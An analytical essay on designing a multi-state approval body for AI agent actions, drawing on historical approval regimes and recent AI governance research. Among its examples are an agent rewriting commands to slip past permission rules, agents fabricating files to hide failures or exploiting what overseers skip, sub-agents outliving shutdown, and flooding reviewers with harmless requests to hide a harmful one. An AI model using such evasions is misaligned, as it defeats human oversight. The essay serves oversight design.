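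Some of the authority also moves to whoever writes the classifier's rules. Anthropic supplies more than 20 default rules on what to block and the instructions for judging consent. Organisations and individual users can add their own rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, an individual developer's exception can override an organisation's ordinary blocking rule, so the organisation must use a stricter kind of rule for anything it wants to forbid outright. A treaty would likewise have to specify which of the body's rules a single government or company could relax.

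Users can set a rule that makes Claude Code ask before running "git push", which sends code to a shared server. But the rule matches only commands that begin with those words, so Claude can get past it by writing the same command in another form. An oversight body that listed the actions needing its approval by name could have the same problem, whereas requiring approval to use the credentials an action needs would work however the agent described the action.

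Supporters of auto mode could argue that removing hundreds of trivial prompts leaves people more attention for plans and high-stakes changes. Anthropic's figures don't show whether that happens. Mitchell and colleagues expect the opposite, because people who rarely intervene lose their skills and their sense of what the system is doing. When Claude Code returns to manual approval after 20 refusals, for example, the user has to start making decisions about an unusually difficult session they have paid little attention to.

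Mitchell and colleagues also warn that a developer who treats quick approvals as a sign of good work may train agents to write confident, simplified plans that people approve without much thought. They have not measured this effect. To detect careless approval, they suggest checking whether people take longer over more complicated requests and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. An approval body could collect both measures from its members, though delegates who knew they were being timed could leave a file open for longer.

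## What the cases share, where they differ, and how an AI approval body could sort its requests

Programmers who approve an agent's commands and diplomats who approve contracts do very different work, but both have received more requests than they could read. The table compares all eight cases.

| Case | Volume | Who approved | If the approver did nothing | What was delayed | What slipped through | Main remedy |
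|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq contracts | 13,038 applications in four years | Fifteen states | The contract passed | Dual-use goods | Kickbacks | Lists of harmless, then of sensitive, goods |
| UN carbon credits | 500–720 projects a year | A ten-member board | The project passed | Projects awaiting a completeness check | Projects that needed no credits | Lists of accepted technologies |
| EU Council | 180 binding acts in 2003 | Ministers | The agreed item passed | GM crops | No clear example | Reading by national officials |
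| Research ethics | 43 applications for one study | A board at each site | The study waited | Low-risk studies | A fictitious device | Exemptions, single boards |
| Medication alerts | 38,409 very severe alerts at one hospital, 2019–2021 | A doctor, often then a pharmacist | The order waited | Very little | A 38½-pill overdose | Severity tiers, fewer alerts |
| Security alerts | Under 5,000 to over 100,000 a day | Analysts | The activity continued | Responses to attacks | The Target breach | Tuning, grouping, automatic closure |
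| Export licences | About 30,500 US applications in 2025 | National officials | The export waited | Sales, even to allies | Allegedly, servers for China | General licences |
| Coding agents | Up to hundreds of prompts per task | The user | The agent waited | The user's own work | 86% of planted dangerous commands | Standing rules, then an AI reviewer |

In all eight cases, people responded to volume mainly by cutting what the approver had to examine. Extra staff helped in some cases, such as when the carbon-credit board cleared its backlog with outside experts. The November 2026 rule on AI chips, by contrast, will probably give American officials more to read.

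The table only partly supports the idea that requests pile up where silence blocks them and get careless approval where silence lets them pass. Doctors and programmers had to click before an order or command went through, and they still approved dangerous ones. Delays hurt them more directly than they hurt ethics boards and export officials. A programmer loses time at every prompt, while a licensing officer loses little by making an exporter wait and may be blamed for a bad approval. Britain was an exception, as it soon dropped its holds on suspicious contracts for the sake of ordinary Iraqis.

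If this explanation is right, a state that expects to profit from the AI will lean towards approval, and one that gains little will lean towards delay. An approval body could therefore have both problems at once.

Reviewers also tended to miss problems they weren't looking for. The Iraq committee searched for weapons technology but approved inflated prices. A hospital's barcode scan confirmed that the pills matched an incorrect order. At Target, by contrast, analysts reportedly found the right alarm, but nobody acted on it.

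### Where an AI differs from other applicants

Human applicants also learn what reviewers accept. Iraq's suppliers labelled kickbacks as service fees, and carbon project developers could rewrite weak justifications without changing their projects. But each company had to learn this for itself, whereas an AI developer can train one model and run thousands of copies that behave the same way.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could choose plans, explanations or timing that hide a problem. They cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach. Training that rewards approvals can produce such behavior without anyone intending it.

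Reid and colleagues recommend keeping safety monitors' scores out of any training signal. An approval body could similarly forbid developers to train models on its decisions. But developers would have a good reason to break that rule, because a model that learns nothing from refusals will keep sending bad requests.

Penalties also work differently. An exporter who lies risks a fine or prison, but Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can sanction an AI or hold it accountable. Any deterrence has to work through the company that trains or runs it.

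The cases also differ in what limits their volume. Iraq could sign only as many contracts as its oil money allowed, and a hospital has only so many patients. The number of AI requests depends largely on how much computing power companies can buy. If computing power doubled every six months and requests grew at the same rate, 30,000 requests a day would become 480,000 in two years. A foreign ministry could easily spend much of that time recruiting and vetting its first readers.

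States may also delay requests for political advantage. A government might want to slow a rival's company or trade its approval for a concession elsewhere, whereas a doctor gains nothing by leaving an alert on the screen. Members of the Iraq committee and CoCom suspected one another of similar motives, so this difference mainly limits how far lessons from hospitals and software apply. Political delay also makes overload harder to diagnose, because it can look just like delay caused by an understaffed ministry.

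### Who defines the categories

At these volumes, pre-authorized categories would have to settle most requests in advance, so the states should define them. The agent should not decide which category its own action belongs to. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a system that sorts actions into seven classes by the technical specification of the tool involved and disregards the model's own description.

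Automatic sorting makes mistakes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model sort software tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. On 100 unfamiliar tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous, it agreed with human labels on the main consequence 90% of the time. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools the bans should have covered, or 11% if it sent uncertain cases to a person. An approval body could avoid some of these errors by having people classify each tool before any agent used it.

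Yan also ran an experiment on how people write rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task.

| How participants controlled the assistant | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 60% |
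| Decided only what an AI reviewer referred to them | 10.0 | 54% |
| Wrote a rule for each of four categories first | 10.9 | 40% |

Participants who wrote rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They therefore had to make most decisions later, and they approved more of the unrequested actions than the other groups did. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group ran automatically.

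Writing rules may have made people less careful afterwards, but the experiment can't show this because the groups differed in several ways. Yan also did not randomly assign some of the rule-writers, and the gap between the rule-writers and the AI-reviewed group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

States could easily make the same choice, because "decide case by case" is the simplest compromise when they disagree about a category. To discourage this, the treaty could require members to estimate how many requests each case-by-case category would produce and show that they have enough staff to read them.

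### Limits, expiry and recall

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests standing permissions for routine tasks that matter little if they fail and are easy to reverse. Here is how a body of fifteen states might write one such category, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Action | Installing a published security update on a server |
| Exclusions | Live control of power, water or transport, and the approval body's own systems |
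| Limit per agent | 100 servers a day, with a tested way to undo each update |
| Cumulative limit | 5,000 servers a day across all agents and developers |
| Expiry | After 12 months, unless the states renew it |
| Recall | By one state for 14 days, or by ten states for longer |
| Records | A full log of every action, open to auditors |

The cumulative limit is necessary because a limit on each agent does not cap the total. If an agent could start 200 sub-agents with the same permission, together they could update 20,000 servers a day.

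*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that enforce such limits. One of them, Bounded Agents, keeps a record of past actions and shared budgets, but its guarantee holds only if the system admits actions one at a time. Otherwise two agents could each find room for 100 more servers and together exceed the limit. A limit that covers several developers also needs a neutral operator for the shared count, and companies may not want that operator to see everything their agents do.

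An action that fits the approved category still needs a check when it runs. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes standing permission from the authorization of a particular request, which also depends on the target and the circumstances. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delayed action can run after its approval has expired. For example, an agent might prepare an update on the last day its category is approved and try to install it a week later.

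*Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a design in which the software refuses any action whose authorization has expired. This makes expiry safe if the states forget to vote, but it can create a sudden backlog. If a category that covers 3,000 requests a day lapsed, all 3,000 could go to the secretariat the next morning. The carbon-credit board had a similar burst when two of its calculation methods expired. Staggering expiry dates and voting early would help.

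Recall should take fewer states than approval. Forethought suggests a similar rule for the data centres in its proposal, where the leaders of every founding member would have access to shutdown switches, but unlocking the model weights would take two-thirds of the founders. One state could suspend the category above immediately in response to a danger, and the 14-day limit would prevent open-ended holds like those in the Iraq committee. But fifteen states taking turns could still suspend it for 210 days, so a second suspension on the same grounds should require a vote.

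A recall also has to reach agents that are already working. Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. They recommend passing the shutdown signal to every sub-agent and giving each one a time limit.

Zhou and Zhang describe another system, VERA, in which an agent shared by several parties keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authorization remains valid. That may suit departments sharing an agent within a company. It would defeat joint consent in a body of states, because an agent that one government had recalled could keep operating under another's permission.

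A recall can also be partial. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes how an agent whose safety evidence weakens can lose the right to act on its own but continue to analyse problems and recommend solutions. Under this approach, the grid software would still report new flaws to engineers while the states investigated.

### Approving plans instead of steps

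For actions outside these categories, the states could approve a whole plan once instead of each step. In the power-grid example, a single request could cover the tests, the installation in four countries and the way to undo it. Reid and colleagues raise approving plans as one possible answer to the wider problem that nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do before it starts. They present it as an open question.

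Approving only a goal is too vague. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant preparing a report from confidential records can process them on its own computer or send them to an outside service, but permission to read the records does not include permission to send them. A plan should therefore name the tools, the targets and anyone who will receive data.

A technical gate can then hold the agent to the plan. In SUDP, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, a user approves a standardized description of an operation. A separate custodian holds the passwords and carries out only the operation that matches the description. To do anything else, the agent has to request approval again.

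Agents often have to change their plans as they learn more, so a very detailed plan could lead to many new approval requests. A loose plan would avoid those requests but leave the agent free to do things the states never considered. For reversible work on software, Mitchell and colleagues describe batch review, in which the reviewer examines all the changes together after the agent completes a unit of work. States could use batch review while a draft fix is still on a test system, but not once it is running on the grid.

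### Sorting 30,000 requests a day

Suppose the categories work well and cover 96% of the 30,000 daily requests estimated at the beginning. The secretariat decides most of the rest, and only 0.1% go to the states.

| Route | Share | Requests a day | Review before the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-authorized | 96% | 28,800 | Automatic check of the conditions |
| Secretariat | 3.9% | 1,170 | Staff examine each request |
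| States | 0.1% | 30 | Members examine it and vote |

At ten minutes per request, the secretariat needs about 24 full-time readers, which is manageable. But if the states can decide only 20 requests a day, their backlog grows by ten a day and reaches 3,650 after a year, even though 99.9% of requests never get to them.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that an escalation percentage is a policy only if it comes with the expected number of cases people will have to decide. Here, the states' share of requests would have to fall to 0.06% to cut their load to 18 a day. If total volume then doubled, that share would produce 36 a day, so the treaty should set a number rather than a percentage.

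Better staffing in the capitals might not raise the limit much. One official in each state could read 30 requests in five hours at ten minutes each. The rest of the time goes to consulting ministries, resolving disagreements and waiting for the slowest member.

The body also needs a rule for the ten requests a day that it can't review. If they passed by default, a third of the most dangerous actions would go ahead without a decision. If they lapsed, developers would submit them again and add to the next day's load. The safest option is probably to make developers pause some of their agents so that they send fewer requests.

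### Limits on the escalation rate

Some recent proposals try to control the number of escalations. Reid and colleagues would set a maximum load for each reviewer and track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on them, and how many planted errors the reviewers catch. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system would have to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

A state could abuse this rule by reading slowly until agents had to stop. To prevent that, the body could base the limit on an agreed staffing level instead of each member's actual pace. A state that fell behind its commitment would then lose its say on the requests it hadn't read, provided enough other states had read them.

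*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that checks an agent's actions against legal instruments and sends unresolved cases to a named person. The instruments also govern how often cases are escalated. If requests came too fast, the system would narrow the agent's authority or require a second approver.

Adding a second approver seems a poor response to a shortage of reading time. Narrowing the agent's authority helps only if some requests are then refused outright. If the agent has to ask about more actions instead, approvers will have even more requests to read.

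Blycha and colleagues also want the software to detect when a person consistently approves one class of action and to propose a standing rule for that class. An approval body could discover useful categories this way. But a reviewer who has stopped reading the requests also approves consistently, so independent experts should re-examine a sample of the approvals before the states adopt the rule.

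Limits on escalation could also make it harder to overwhelm reviewers on purpose. Using the same simulated reviewer, who tires, Turan models an attacker who hides one harmful action among many harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of harmless actions, an attacker who submits 50 harmless actions has a 40% chance of success. If it escalates 26%, the attacker needs about 100 before the chance rises above zero. With 250, the chance reaches about 80% under either policy.

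None of the three proposals has been tested on an approval body. Turan's figures follow from an assumed rate of fatigue. Blycha and colleagues still plan to measure how well their safeguards work in simulations, and accept that their system cannot guarantee that a person evaluates a request well. Reid and colleagues offer guidance for organisations, based partly on research into fatigue and automation, but don't report testing the limits they propose.

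### What a 1% audit can find

Nobody reads the 28,800 pre-authorized actions beforehand, so the body has to audit some of them afterwards. A 1% random sample is 288 a day, or about six full-time auditors at ten minutes each. The chance of finding at least one violation depends on how many there are:

| Violations | Chance that the audit finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
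| 300 | 95% |

The formula is 1 − 0.99^n, where n is the number of violations. It assumes that auditors recognise every violation they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one out of 100 drops to 39%.

Audits are good at catching repeated misconduct but very poor at catching a single disastrous action. An action that could cause a catastrophe the first time it goes wrong should therefore not be in a pre-authorized category, even if it rarely goes wrong.

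The states also could not treat a month of clean audits as proof that fewer than ten violations a day were getting through. If ten a day got through for 30 days, the auditors would still have a 5% chance of finding none of the 300.

The body could sample risky actions more heavily. With the same six auditors, it could check 5% of the riskiest tenth of actions and about 0.56% of the others. Compared with sampling all actions at the same rate, a violation in the riskiest tenth would be five times as likely to be found, and one elsewhere about half as likely. Computers should draw the sample only after the actions are complete. Otherwise an agent, or the company running it, might behave better when it expects an audit.

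### One AI reviewer or fifteen

An AI could examine all 30,000 requests, including those in pre-authorized categories, and refer suspicious ones to people. Some evidence suggests that this kind of review helps. In the Trajectory Labs tests of hidden instructions, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 6% in an automatic review mode, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). States would also have to decide who should choose and run the reviewer, which is a harder question.

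One shared reviewer model would be cheapest. It would also apply the same standard to every developer, and the states could test it together. But any blind spot would affect every state, and agents would only have to learn to get past one reviewer. The states would also have to trust the company and government behind the model, which is difficult if that government already holds most of the votes.

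Each state could run its own model instead. Suppose fifteen models each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If their mistakes were unrelated, almost no dangerous requests would get past all fifteen. But if every model missed the same 8%, perhaps because they were all trained on similar data, that 8% would still get through.

An incident from 2025 suggests that mistakes can spread between models from different companies. Reid and colleagues describe four AI agents organising an event together, some built on OpenAI's o3 and others on Anthropic's Claude models. The o3 agent referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist, and a Claude agent created an empty file with a matching name. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Reid and colleagues conclude that a mix of models is a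 real but limited safeguard. One incident can't show how often that safeguard fails, and separate reviewers that didn't share files might do better.

More models also mean more false alarms. If one model wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless requests, the rate in Anthropic's early test, it produces about 120 false alarms a day from 30,000 requests. If fifteen models make unrelated errors at that rate and any one of them can flag a request, they produce about 1,750 a day. Even 120 is six times what the states can decide in a day, so the secretariat would have to examine the flags first.

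Blycha and colleagues would let an AI reviewer restrict an agent or call for human approval, but never grant it more authority. This protects against a bad reviewer if the default is refusal. But for a pre-authorized action the default is permission, so failing to flag a danger has the same effect as approving it.

The states could also ban AI review for a few classes of request, such as the release of model weights. A broader ban would require many more staff. If each request took an official a full day, every state would need 30 officials just to read 30 requests a day, but only two to read two. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because an official with a long file can always ask a chatbot for a summary.

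Mitchell and colleagues describe a milder rule, in which reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. This preserves some independent judgement, lets officials keep a useful tool, and leaves a record for auditors. States could combine it with a shared model for routine requests and require at least two separately built models for serious ones. The tests of auto mode suggest that the extra model should also see different information, such as the result of a trial run.

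### Who answers for mistakes

Responsibility is easiest to assign if each state runs its own AI reviewer. A government that relied on its reviewer and approved a harmful request would have to explain why. With a shared reviewer, the developer of the agent, the developer of the reviewer, the secretariat and the member states could blame one another.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises naming the person or role that owns a decision before an agent starts work, because no one can be held accountable for the verdict on an escalation that has no owner. Blycha and colleagues would record every approval against a named person. An approval body could name one official in each capital for every request. It could also make the agent's developer pay for damage caused by a false or incomplete description, much as the carbon-credit rules made auditors replace excess credits in some cases.

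But attaching names and penalties to approvals can also make officials too cautious. An official who may lose their career over one bad approval, but faces no consequence for a late one, has a strong reason to ask for more time. Performance reviews would therefore have to count harmful delays as well as harmful approvals.

### Whether reading a summary counts as consent

Most delegates will never read a full file. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for company agents, even the person who decides on a risky plan receives only a summary. If an AI wrote the summary and another AI recommended approval, a state could consent to an action that none of its officials had really considered.

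In the Australian tax case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which Blycha and colleagues discuss, most of the appeal judges ruled that a computer-produced letter was not a decision. They reasoned that an authorised officer has to think a matter through and reach a conclusion. The case concerned Australian law, so it would not settle what counts as consent under a treaty. But a government that regretted an approval could make a similar argument, so the treaty should say in advance whether a model's output can bind a state.

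But people often consent to actions they never see. Blycha and colleagues compare a person who sets rules for an AI agent to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares. Each later trade can fairly be attributed to the investor. By the same reasoning, states that understood and approved a category of actions have consented to the actions within it. The argument is weaker for a request outside every category, because nobody has already decided how to treat it.

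EU ministers approve many laws unread, but officials who answer to each government have examined the text and could have objected. This suggests a reasonable test for these requests. A delegate who reads only a summary can fairly claim to consent if someone working for the same state has read the file and can stop the approval. If only the shared secretariat has read it, the state is relying on a body it doesn't control.

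Small states may not have such a reader for every request. They could share one with trusted allies, or abstain and let other states decide. A treaty could also let a state withdraw its approval if the summary left out required information, but this would help little once the agent had acted.
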